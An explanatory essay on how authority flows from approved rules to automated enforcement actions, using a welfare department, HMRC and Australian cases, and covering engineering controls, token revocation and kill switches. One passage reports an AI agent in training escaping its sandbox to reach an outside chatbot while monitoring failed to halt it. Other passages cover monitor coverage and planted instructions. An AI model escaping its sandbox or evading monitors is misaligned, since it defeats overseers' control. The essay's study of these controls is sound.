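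How a reviewer handles each case seems to matter as much as the number of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the known remedies for automation bias. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and give written reasons whether or not they agree with it. Managers can audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed, and make sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt anyone's career. These measures take time, so they are feasible at 24 cases a day but not at 500.

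The officer's 24 cases might then include every renewed suspension, every match that rests on a name alone and anything close to the $2,000 limit. Software would have to pick these cases and would miss some. Hossain and colleagues' monitor for forbidden workflows detected 89% of them, so about one in nine would not have reached a reviewer. Adding a few cases chosen at random would reveal some of what the software misses. The department could also include some suspensions it knows are wrong and measure how many the officer catches. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to democratic review, before they may use the algorithm.

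Replacing the officer with an automated reviewer may improve accuracy, since Anthropic's automated check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But a program holds no office, so its approval doesn't link the suspension to a person who had the right to suspend the payment. On a day when the officer reviews 24 cases properly, the only authority for the other 476 suspensions comes from the limits and rules that the head approved in advance.

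## From an approved rule to a particular action

The rule that the department head approved in January lets the system hold back a payment for 14 days where payroll records show wages that the claimant did not declare. The department's argument for the suspension of 3 March starts from that approval and has three lines:

1. The head authorised, for every claimant x, suspending x if x meets condition B (undeclared wages on the payroll record).
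2. This claimant, c, meets condition B.
3. So the head authorised suspending c.

The general argument is that whoever approves a rule authorises every result of it. The inference is valid, and governments could not work without something like it. A minister who signs a new pension rate authorises millions of payments without seeing any pensioner's name, and those payments are still accepted as authorised. Enforcement rules are a harder case because they take something away, and because condition B stands in for a judgement about the person.

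### Four suspensions that fit the rule

Suppose a payroll clerk mistypes a digit and a stranger's wages are added to the claimant's record. Condition B is about records, so she meets it. The claim holds up fairly well here, since anyone who approves a rule that runs on records knows that some records are wrong. But the head can only have accepted the error rate they had some reason to expect.

That rate can change without anyone approving the change. HMRC, the British tax authority, matched Child Benefit claims against Home Office travel data to find people who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. According to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, a 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments. For the first full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early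 check against payroll records. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, more than 8,000 of whom were genuine. In March 2026, The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* put the number wrongly suspended higher, at about 13,700, with 9,600 ineligible and 500 unresolved. Some families had booked flights but never taken them, including one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

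Even on the lower count, a third of the suspensions affected the wrong people. The auditors found that HMRC had made key decisions without enough scrutiny or a formal risk assessment. Whoever approved the pilot had not approved this error rate, and it is unclear whether anyone had.

In the next suspension, the data are correct. A court orders a former employer to pay a claimant wages she earned four years ago, before she claimed any benefit. The money arrives in February, and the payroll record shows it. She did not declare it as February earnings because she did no work that month. The wording of the rule covers her, but its author never thought about back pay. If the head would have said "of course not" when asked whether to suspend her, it is odd to say that the head authorised the suspension.

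A couple, their adult daughter and a grandmother live in a third home, and each receives a payment of $1,240. The system finds an undeclared wage slip for each of them and suspends all four payments on the same morning. Each suspension is within the limits on amount, length and daily number, but the household loses $4,960. The head authorised each suspension but not the combination, just as a doctor who approves each of four drugs has not approved taking them together.

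Sometimes the total penalty is deliberate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes Australia's penalties for job seekers who persistently miss appointments or other required tasks. They lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payment cancelled, with a four-week wait before they can get it back. That adds up to seven weeks without a payment that the Ombudsman already puts below the poverty line. The total is harsh, but the designers chose the sequence that produces it.

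Finally, suppose the rule exempts anyone with a "reasonable excuse" and a language model reads claimants' explanations. A woman writes that she missed the declaration because she spent the month with her son in hospital. The model rejects her excuse because it accepts illness only when the claimant is the one who is ill. That condition isn't written down, and nobody in the department knows about it. The head approved only the phrase "reasonable excuse", but the model's interpretation of it decided the case. A new version of the model could change that interpretation overnight without any change to the approved text. Human officials also interpret the phrase differently from one another, but guidance and appeals make their interpretations more consistent over time. The department could reduce the problem by running a few thousand old cases through the model before the head signs, so that the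 head knows what results the rule produces. It would have to repeat this test every time the model was updated.

### A power that cannot be spent in advance

Lawyers have a further objection, which applies even to a good rule. When a statute says that an official *may* do something, it gives the official a power to judge. Under the rule against fettering a discretion, the official cannot adopt a rule for using that power and then refuse to look beyond it.

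A public authority with discretion may adopt rules for using it. The leading case is the House of Lords decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Board of Trade could make grants towards new equipment and had decided to pay nothing on items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority will often develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule", and saw no objection as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". Officials had carefully considered everything the company had to say, so the £25 limit stood.

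The Home Office failed that test in *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a Court of Appeal case. Jeanell Hippolyte, whose father came to Britain from St Lucia in 1956, applied for permanent residence under the Windrush Scheme for long-settled Commonwealth citizens and their children. She did not meet the continuous residence requirement because she had spent some years abroad. Her lawyers asked the Home Office to use its general power to make an exception. It replied that discretion was not appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met". The court held that the Home Office had failed to use its discretion at all. Lord Justice Singh added that there were no factors the minister could refuse to consider, and that even a policy on how to apply must allow exceptions. An authority that accepted only online applications, for example, might have to read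 a letter from someone without a computer.

The court also refused to uphold the decision by guessing that Hippolyte would have lost anyway. So a department that never considered a person's circumstances cannot easily defend itself by saying it would have reached the same result. The law firm Capsticks, in *Discretion restated* (2026), took the case as a warning against a "computer says no" approach as automation spreads.

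This changes the first line of the welfare department's argument. The head can authorise suspending everyone who meets condition B, *unless a claimant has something to say that calls for a different answer*, in which case somebody with the power to change the result has to consider it. The claimant with back pay clearly has something to say. If she can reply only through a web form with three tick boxes, none of which covers back pay, her suspension is open to challenge even though the rule is sensible.

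Timing also matters, because British Oxygen and Hippolyte were asking for something they did not yet have, while the claimant loses her money before she can make her case. When HMRC relaunched its scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending any payments.

The software behind the Australian penalties left no room for judgement. Until April 2022 the law said that officials *must* reduce or cancel the payment of a job seeker who persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could decide against a penalty that would be pointless or disproportionate. The explanatory material mentioned someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up the same afternoon. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable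 excuse, without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that this happened to 964 people before the responsible secretary paused such cancellations in July 2024, and concluded that they were unlawful.

The deeming provision in Australian social security law did not change the Ombudsman's view. A decision can be attributed to the right office and still be unlawful because nobody there made the judgement the statute requires. The finding is an opinion, not a court ruling, and the Ombudsman says in its guidance to agencies that the courts have not clearly settled whether an official must exercise every discretion in person.

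### Steady rules and tired officials

The rule against fettering protects individual judgement, which does not always help the claimant. Officials have bad days, favourites and backlogs, and a benefits officer with 43 seconds for each case can hardly weigh its merits. In a lecture, *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Lord Sales (2023), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued that accurate automation can promote the rule of law, partly because applying rules consistently removes capriciousness. He also thought that well-built systems could leave a better record of their reasons. He cited research on a tool used by police in Durham that predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced officers did.

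This is a good reply to anyone who would replace the rule with an official's hunch. Two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer, and if the rule is written down, both can see what it was. It is a weaker reply for the four suspensions, because applying a rule consistently also repeats any mistake in it. An official who misreads one travel record in twenty harms scattered individuals, while a flawed rule harms everyone who fits it, and does so within weeks.

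Totals can also make a flawed rule look successful. The National Audit Office's full report, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), gives HMRC's estimate that the Child Benefit scheme returned £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government usually expects. Someone who approved the scheme on that figure would have seen no reason to stop it.

The argument from consistency is weakest for the language model. If the model's reading of "reasonable excuse" shifts with the wording of a letter or with an update, the department gets neither a steady rule nor a person's judgement. The department also cannot count on the courts to correct this, because judicial review is in some ways not yet well suited to scrutinising such systems, as Sales (2025) discussed in a later lecture.

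Lord Reid's formula is to apply the rule to everyone but listen to anyone with something new to say. Following it takes a lot of work. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about its 23,794 enquiries, roughly one for each.

### A check outside the model

Engineers have also tried to close this gap by controlling what happens just before an action takes effect. The simplest way is to put the check where the AI model cannot influence it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and "never breaks the department's policy" is such a property. So no tool can inspect the code of every possible AI agent and correctly determine whether it will follow the policy. But a program can easily check a single request if the request has a fixed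 format.

McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, therefore separates working something out from doing it:

1. The compliance system, including any model inside it, can only write a description of what it wants: *suspend, claimant c, $1,240, 14 days*. It has no other way to reach the ledger.
2. A separate component, which does the work of both the decision point and the enforcement point, performs the action or refuses it.
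3. The component's record of the decision is part of the same step, so the log cannot drift away from what happened.

McCann argues that monitoring an agent from outside is weaker because some route will escape the monitor. If monitoring covers 99% of actions and each action is independent, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance is 63% after 100 actions and over 99% after the department's daily 500. The independence assumption is crude, since a real system uses the same few routes repeatedly, but the chance of an escape still rises with the number of actions.

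If the checking component also keeps a running total for each household, it can stop the four simultaneous suspensions. It would let the other three cases through, because they are exactly what the approved rule describes. McCann states explicitly that the guarantees, which rest on 454 machine-checked theorems, concern whether the system enforces its policy, and that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. A flawless checkpoint in front of HMRC's scheme would have passed all 8,000 wrongful suspensions. It might even make a bad rule more harmful, because it removes the clerk who would have hesitated over the back pay.

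### Evidence from independent sources

A checkpoint knows only what the request contains. In June 2026 a paper proposed making the facts come from elsewhere. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions already treat powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance on drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source, and nobody polices the doctor's private reasoning. For the benefits case, the method would work like this:

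1. The compliance system declares that it wants to suspend claimant c's payment. A separate program, the hub, replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The system collects a signed statement from each source. The tax office confirms that c earned wages in February, the declarations office confirms that c did not declare them, and a household register confirms that nobody else at the address is under suspension. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the system cannot reuse the statement for another claimant or another month.
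3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier, the expiry times and whether anything is missing. It then applies a fixed policy to the stated facts, and refuses unless the policy allows the action.
4. If the policy allows it, the hub carries out the suspension or issues a narrow permission for it, and logs the decision with the evidence.

The compliance system passes on the other offices' evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not hold their keys. This is the best engineering safeguard against a mistyped digit, but how much it helps depends on whether the offices' errors are independent. Suppose the payroll feed and the tax office each wrongly show undeclared wages for one claimant in 20. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for only one claimant in 400. If the tax office merely copies the payroll feed, both will be wrong for one in 20, and collecting more signatures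 will not lower that rate. The payroll check that HMRC dropped, then restored after complaints began, was an independent second source.

Salfeld-Nebgen lists the method's limits. The hub verifies that a source signed a statement but doesn't check whether the statement is true. An airline could truthfully certify a booking for a family that never left home, so it matters a great deal whether the policy requires proof of a booking or of a departure. A harmful plan split into individually legitimate steps will also pass, as will anything a wrong policy permits. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method is poorly suited to high-volume routine work. The paper presents a working prototype and two worked examples but no measurements.

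The list of evidence could include a named officer's statement that she has read the claimant's reply. This would build the rule against fettering discretion into the software, although her signature would have the same weaknesses as any other approval.

### Authority for a stated purpose

A grant can also include its purpose. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to some amount. A refund under the limit is within its authority, yet the owner may have wanted a manager to look at it, or no refunds at all during a busy season. The paper's proposed system, AgentBound, requires three separate verdicts before each action and applies the strictest. The first is based on the grant, the second on rules the owner has signed about how the agent should behave, and the third on a description of what the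 action does and whether anyone can undo it, supplied by the system that will carry it out. If the grant forbids an action, no later approval can allow it.

The head of the welfare department might sign a purpose such as "to prevent payments to people who are not entitled to them, while the department checks". Engineers would turn this into conditions. An enquiry must be open, the suspension must end when the enquiry closes, and the system must send a letter instead where that would be enough. The ledger's description would show that it cannot record an end date for a hold, so the system would not use the ledger unattended.

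Ending the authority when the task ends is perhaps the most useful part. Bucci and colleagues call it "ghost execution" when a valid token keeps authorising actions after its purpose is over. They note that OAuth's structured requests can declare a purpose when the server issues a token, but provide no way to withdraw the authority once that purpose has ended.

The weakness is that somebody has to translate the purpose into conditions that can be tested. A condition such as "an enquiry is open" is easy to test, but deciding whether a suspension helps "to prevent payments to people who are not entitled" takes interpretation. If a language model does the interpreting, the problem with "reasonable excuse" arises again when it interprets the purpose. Letting the agent state its own purpose doesn't help much either. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, for instance, cannot tell whether an agent's declared intent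 matches what the human wanted.

| Suspension | Check at the point of action | Independent evidence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's wages on the record | Lets it through | Stops it if a second source disagrees | Lets it through |
| Back pay that nobody foresaw | Lets it through | Stops it only if the policy asks when the claimant did the work | May refer it to a person, if the owner's rules send unusual cases there |
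| Four payments in one home | Stops it if the component keeps household totals | Stops it if a household register must confirm | Stops it if the rules protect a minimum income |
| A narrow reading of "reasonable excuse" | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless an officer must confirm the reading | Lets it through |

Almost every success in the table depends on someone having foreseen the problem and written a condition for it. The engineering solutions therefore reduce the need for a person who will listen to the claimant, but do not eliminate it.

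### How much of a policy survives translation

The conditions usually come from a statute or a policy document, and some sentences convert into automatic checks much better than others. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that a rule suits an automatic check if the relevant facts are available to a machine beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, it needs little social or ethical judgement, and a later correction would come too late. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" both convert well. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" does not, and Koch leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. By the same tests, the department can easily automate its $2,000 ceiling but can hardly automate "reasonable excuse" at all.

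The numbers Koch collects are about recognising harmful actions. No agent scored above 60% for safety on the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark. On WebGuard, another benchmark, leading models without special safeguards predicted the outcome of an action on a website less than 60% of the time and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. ToolSafe, which checked each step before it ran, cut harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average, while agents completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. Newer models probably do better. None of these tests measures whether a written policy kept its meaning when somebody turned it into code. Koch calls this policy fidelity and puts it first among the things to evaluate, but leaves the measuring to future work.

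There is almost as little evidence on whether agents stay within a purpose. The closest figure comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor detected 89% of forbidden workflows in tests where the user had clearly stated what was off limits, but statutory purposes are seldom that clear.

In Australia's penalty system, the translation failed over one word, "may", and the error lasted more than two years. The department's policy staff told the Commonwealth Ombudsman they had thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked. The lawyers had thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant, and said the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions. Both agencies said they had changed nothing because the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice. A later review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the system's logic matched neither the policy nor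 the intent of the legislation. Nobody had told the programmers there was anything to change, so better code would not have prevented the error.

### Real permissions, wrong party

So far the compliance system has acted on its own behalf, but many components act on requests from others. This creates a problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a component that has it, the deputy, to use it for them. Suppose a shared payments service can place holds for both the welfare and the housing offices. If it checks only its own permissions, a request from the housing office can produce a hold on a welfare payment, which the service is permitted to place but the housing office is not.

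The usual remedy is to judge a request by the authority of whoever made it, not by what the deputy is able to do. With AI agents it can be hard to tell who made the request, because an agent reads instructions and ordinary documents in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of information came from. Before any action, a component outside the agent uses both to check what authority is available and whether the source of the text that prompted the action was entitled to use it. A line in a payroll file may be good evidence about wages, but it does not authorize a suspension. A purpose check alone may not catch an action prompted by such a line, and Kaul and colleagues expressly exclude attacks through planted instructions from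 what AgentBound is designed to stop.

Bucci and colleagues also point out that a delegate with several grants may combine them to do more than any one of them was meant to allow. Suppose the compliance system also works for the housing office, which lets it pause rent support of up to $1,500. Both grants are sound, and the system stays within each. One claimant then loses $1,240 from welfare and $1,500 from housing in the same week. The total is $2,740, although the welfare head had capped the loss at $2,000 and the housing office at $1,500.

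As with the limit of 500 a day, no check on a single request can reveal this. The missing rule must cover all the grants together. For each household h, the total withheld from h must stay below some limit L, which requires a count that the two offices share. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions and enforcement while agents are running as the two main unresolved gaps.

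Engineers can build the shared count, but setting the limit L requires authority. The welfare head has no power over rent support, and the housing office has none over welfare payments, so neither can impose a limit on the total. They could agree on one, but unless the law lets them bind each other, either could withdraw. A firm limit requires a statute or an office with power over both programs.

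## Withdrawing authority, and authority that lapses unnoticed

The head of the welfare department can pull out of an agreement with the housing office, and can also withdraw the compliance system's grant. Suppose on 10 March the head hears about the claimant with back pay and decides that the system should stop suspending people until somebody has rewritten the rule. The grant runs until 30 June and the signed tokens behind it are still genuine, so the ledger will keep accepting suspensions until it receives notice of the decision.

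This is revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before it would have ended. Expiry happens at a time set in the grant, here the last minute of 30 June, so a program needs only a clock to detect it. Revocation is harder to detect because someone has to tell the program. A grant can also lapse when something it depended on has gone, such as the enquiry it served or the person who gave it, while the token stays valid. Neither a clock nor a list of withdrawn grants will reveal a lapse unless somebody notices the change and records it.

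### How the news reaches the ledger

Short-lived tokens need the least new machinery. The department's authorization server gives the compliance system a token that works for five minutes, and keeps replacing it until someone tells the server to stop. The ledger already rejects expired tokens, so it doesn't need to change. The last token issued before the server stops will still work until it expires.

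The department can instead keep long-lived tokens and publish a list of the withdrawn ones, which the ledger fetches periodically. Asor's signed chain works this way. The ledger's copy is always a little old, and an attacker who feeds the ledger yesterday's list can hide today's withdrawal. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes a prototype for withdrawing agents' grants that guards against this. Each version of its list includes the number of entries and a hash of the history, so a service that has seen one version will reject an older or rewritten one. The prototype has no defence against a new version that never arrives.

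The ledger could also check with the server whether a token is still active, using a 2015 standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. If it does so before every suspension, a withdrawal takes effect as soon as the server has recorded it. The standard also lets services reuse a result for a while, which brings back the delay of a short-lived token. The IETF's 2013 standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, lets an app cancel only its own tokens. The compliance system could use it to give up its own authority, but the head would need another control, such as the server's administration page, to withdraw that authority.

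Or the server can push a signal to the ledger as soon as the head decides. The Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, two related specifications, define how to send such messages. Bucci and colleagues think these are the most likely way to send news about an agent's authority, but note that some of that news, such as when a task is over, has no standard source yet. Messages also get lost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme for AI agents that pushes each withdrawal to the agent and to everyone it deals with. If the message doesn't arrive, others can rely on the agent's credential only until it expires.

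Withdrawing one token in a delegation chain removes the authority of every agent that depends on it. The matching agent must present tokens 0, 1 and 2 together, so if the director withdraws token 1, requests from both the compliance system and the matching agent fail. Nobody has to contact the matching agent or get its cooperation. Blycha and colleagues see this as an answer to the worry that stopping an agent might mean finding each of its sub-agents. However, withdrawing the token does not stop the programs, and a service that never checks the chain will go on serving them.

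### How many actions follow the order

Let v be the number of actions per second, δ the time the order takes to reach the server that issues tokens, and L the life left on the last token. The number of actions that still go through after the order is:

N = v × (δ + L)

The two times add up because the server may issue one more token just before the order arrives, and that token stays valid for its full life. Liu and colleagues give this worst case, with L equal to the token's whole life, but on average about half of that life is left when the order arrives. If the server also pushes a signal to the ledger, the window shrinks to the time the signal takes, and δ + L applies only if the signal goes missing.

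Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, is a working system of this kind for halting jobs on the company's research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identifier, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room at every request for output. Once a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses the job's later requests. OpenAI put the check there because researchers write and often change the code for individual jobs, but all the jobs reach the models through a few shared routes. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order. This delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which acts like a short-lived token, and the company is trying to eliminate it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

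The table applies the formula to the welfare department and, for scale, to Australia's disability insurance scheme. For the disability scheme, the calculation treats all 660,000 daily claims as if one program handled them at an even rate. The calculation for the five-minute token is based on the order taking ten seconds to reach the server.

| Time from the order to the last action | 500 suspensions, spread over the day | 500 suspensions in a batch, ten a second | 660,000 claims, spread over the day |
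|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, as in Control Room | 0.2 | 350 | 267 |
| 5 minutes 10 seconds, with a five-minute token | 1.8 | 500 | 2,368 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 500 | 27,500 |
| 2.5 hours | 52 | 500 | 68,750 |

The speed of the system matters as much as the life of the token. If the department runs its suspensions as a morning batch and the head orders a stop just as the batch starts, 350 suspensions go through even if the stop takes effect in 35 seconds. With five-minute tokens the whole batch goes through, and only the daily limit caps it at 500. Spreading the same work over the day has no downside and lets only one or two through.

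The last row comes from an OpenAI incident in September, before the company announced Control Room. An agent in training found a gap in its sandbox and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether it ought to have, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Both the formula and the 35-second figure measure time only from when somebody gives the order. Australia unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments for more than two years before the secretary paused the cancellations, and no token lifetime would have made much difference.

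### What a check costs

Checking every time removes L from the formula. The usual objection is the computing time, but for most enforcement systems this is small. If a check takes 50 milliseconds, the department's 500 suspensions need 25 seconds of checking a day, and 660,000 claims a day need fewer than eight checks a second. The chain arithmetic is also quick. In Liu and colleagues' prototype, verifying the proof behind a withdrawal took about 46 milliseconds in a network of 200 agents and 464 in one of 2,000, and a service does this when it learns of the withdrawal, not at every action. OpenAI has a better reason to cache, because Control Room covers every request for output across its research.

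Outages are a bigger problem. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. When the ledger gets no response from the server, it can either continue as before or stop, which is called failing closed. Control Room fails closed, so all research requests stop if it breaks down. If the welfare department's system did the same, outages would delay about 180 suspensions a year, which is a small drawback.

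Failing closed can hurt people when the blocked action would have helped them. If the ledger needed the same check before releasing a held payment, a claimant whose 14 days were over would have to keep waiting for her money during an outage. The department should let releases through without the check. Bucci and colleagues allow for such exceptions, for instance in emergencies, provided that the designers choose and justify them openly. Attackers can exploit either choice. If the ledger fails open, a thief with a withdrawn token will try to knock out the server, and if it fails closed, a fraudster might do the same to get a few days without enforcement.

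It also helps to record why the ledger refused. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, separates "deny", where the software could establish the facts and they ruled out the action, from "halt", where it could not establish them. In an example about a bank transfer, the software needs the account's state, the limit and a risk reading, and it halts if its uncertainty about any of them is above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk reading with an uncertainty of 0.35 therefore halts a transfer that is otherwise fine. After a halt, the software looks for the missing facts and repeats the whole evaluation. This suits the welfare department, because a halted suspension may go ahead once the server is back if its grant still holds, but a denied one should not. If the server fails late on 30 June and recovers on 1 July, the second evaluation denies the suspension because the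 grant has expired.

Fernandez proves that under these rules no action runs unless the software has established its authority. The proof assumes that people have listed the right facts to look up and set a sensible threshold. The software will not check whether the head has changed her mind unless someone has put that on the list.

### Why browsers stopped asking about certificates

The web has tried most of these mechanisms at very large scale. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to that site. If a thief copies the key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers could download the authority's list of revoked certificates, or ask it about a single certificate through a protocol named OCSP.

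When an online check for revocation got no answer, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a fault at one certificate authority would have made thousands of sites unreachable. But a thief who can intercept someone's connection can usually block the check too. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making them routinely in 2012.

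Site owners did not reliably ask for revocation either. In April 2014 engineers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private keys from the memory of web servers. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that three weeks later, owners had replaced only about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked only about 13%, even though they had an obvious reason to act and a working way to do it.

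Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, was handling about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025. It closed the service that August, partly for privacy, because each request could show the authority which site somebody was visiting. A department that queries a server about every suspension creates a similar record, although the department owns both the server and the system querying it.

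The industry has turned to shorter certificate lifetimes instead. Web certificates had been limited to 398 days since 2020. In April 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers voted to reduce this limit to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, which is short enough that industry rules don't require revocation. Revocation is still used, though, and in 2025 Firefox began downloading a compressed record of all revoked certificates so that it can check certificates on the user's own computer.

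A browser has to deal with millions of sites run by strangers, and its maker loses users if pages fail to load. The welfare ledger has one issuer, and its delays mostly help claimants. The department can therefore check the ledger every time and refuse to proceed when it gets no answer, which browser makers decided they could not do. Heartbleed is the more worrying precedent for the department, which also depends on someone remembering to withdraw the grant.

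### A shared agent with two valid chains

Withdrawing authority is simple when each agent gets it from only one source. Suppose the welfare and housing offices have each allowed the same matching agent to read payroll records for them, and the agent passes some of the work to a translation program. The welfare director then withdraws her grant. If every agent below that grant has to stop, the matching agent and the translation program stop, and so does the housing office's work, although the housing office withdrew nothing.

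Liu and colleagues define who ought to lose authority. Let G be the network of all current grants and e the one to withdraw. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that at least one unbroken chain connects to a root of authority. Then the agents that should lose authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. The matching agent still has the housing chain for payroll records, so no agent loses access to them. The calculation has to run separately for each permission. Only the welfare office had let the matching agent read benefit declarations, so the agent loses access to those.

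The opposite mistake happens when a chain of authority extends outside the organisation. If the matching agent had passed work to a contractor's agent, withdrawing authority only in the department's own records would miss the contractor's agent, which would keep authority that nobody backs any more.

To test this, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one grantor. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant:

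- Cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant hit exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid chain, this method wrongly cut it off.
- Cutting off only the agents in the withdrawing organisation's own records was right 49% of the time. It missed some agents in all 880 cases where the loss should have crossed into another organisation.
- The formula was right every time, but it also supplied the definition of "right".

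The researchers chose the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often these mistakes happen in practice. Shared components do seem common. In 31 of 47 diagrams they extracted from 28 outside applications, at least one component had more than one caller.

Withdrawals made at the same time can leave an agent with access that nobody authorises. If the welfare and housing offices both withdraw on the same morning, and the software works out each withdrawal against the previous day's network, it treats the other office's chain as still valid each time, so the agent keeps its access. In simulated networks this error affected about 21% of joint withdrawals. The software can avoid it by treating the withdrawals as one set, or by removing the first grant from the network before working out the second.

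All of this assumes that one valid chain is enough. Where a law requires two offices to agree before anyone may see a record, the agent should lose access as soon as either withdraws, so the formula gives the wrong answer. Somebody has to decide from the statute which rule applies.

### When the order and the action cross

Suppose the director revokes the compliance system's authority at 10:00, and 20 milliseconds later the system, in another building, sends a suspension. The revocation takes 50 milliseconds to reach the ledger and the suspension takes 10. The suspension arrives first and the ledger accepts it, although the director had already withdrawn the authority.

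Bucci and colleagues describe such an order and request as concurrent in the sense of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, meaning that neither could have influenced the other because no message had time to pass between them. Faster networks shorten the delay but cannot eliminate it. The ledger can make the outcome definite by handling messages one at a time and treating the check and the change to the payment as a single step, so that no withdrawal can take effect between them. An order that arrives just after the suspension is still too late.

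Zhou and Zhang argue that what the order can still achieve depends on how far the action has gone. The table applies their analysis to one suspension.

| State of the suspension when the order arrives | What revocation does | What else the department has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system has decided on it but not sent it | The ledger refuses it | Nothing |
| The system sent it and the connection failed before any reply | It blocks a second attempt, but nobody knows whether the first one worked | Ask the ledger, and count the suspension towards the day's 500 until the answer is clear |
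| The payment is on hold | Nothing, and the hold runs to its end date | Order the release of the payment |
| The system has sent the claimant's file to a contractor | It blocks further reading, but the contractor keeps the copy | Rely on whatever controls apply to the copy |

Unknown outcomes are harder to handle with AI agents than with ordinary software. An ordinary program that gets no reply sends the same request again under the same identifier, so the ledger can detect the repeat. An agent may reword the request, split it in two or try another tool, and the ledger treats the result as a new request.

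The third row matters most to claimants. The system suspended $1,240 on 3 March, when its grant was in force, and withdrawing the grant on 10 March does not reverse the suspension. Unless the head also orders the payment's release, the claimant goes without the money until 17 March, under a rule that the head has already abandoned.

Delay helps more than speed here. If the ledger waits for a time D before a suspension takes effect, an order can still catch everything in the queue. Suppose a fault starts, staff take a time d to notice it, and the order takes a time s to work. The number of wrongful suspensions that take effect is:

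v × max(0, d + s − D)

If a fault causes 500 wrongful suspensions a day and staff notice it after three days, 1,500 take effect if there is no waiting period, but none do if each waits a week. HMRC's month of notice before it stops a Child Benefit payment has the same effect, whatever the reasons for it. A week's wait also means paying ineligible people for another week. Suspending benefits can usually wait that long, but blocking a hacked account can't.

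### People who were not told

Suppose the matching agent regularly buys records from a commercial payroll company at $1 each, and the department has always paid the bills. The director withdraws the agent's authority at 9:00 and tells only her own staff. By 9:05 the agent has ordered another 20,000 records. Under the ordinary law of agency, the department may well owe the $20,000.

The reason is apparent authority, also called ostensible authority. If you lead someone to believe that another person acts for you, that person's dealings with them can still bind you until they have notice that the arrangement is over. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let a trader believe that his wife could buy on his account. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept ordering from the trader, who did not know of his insanity. After he recovered, the court made him pay.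 Although he could not have warned anyone, he, rather than the trader, had created the impression that she could buy for him.

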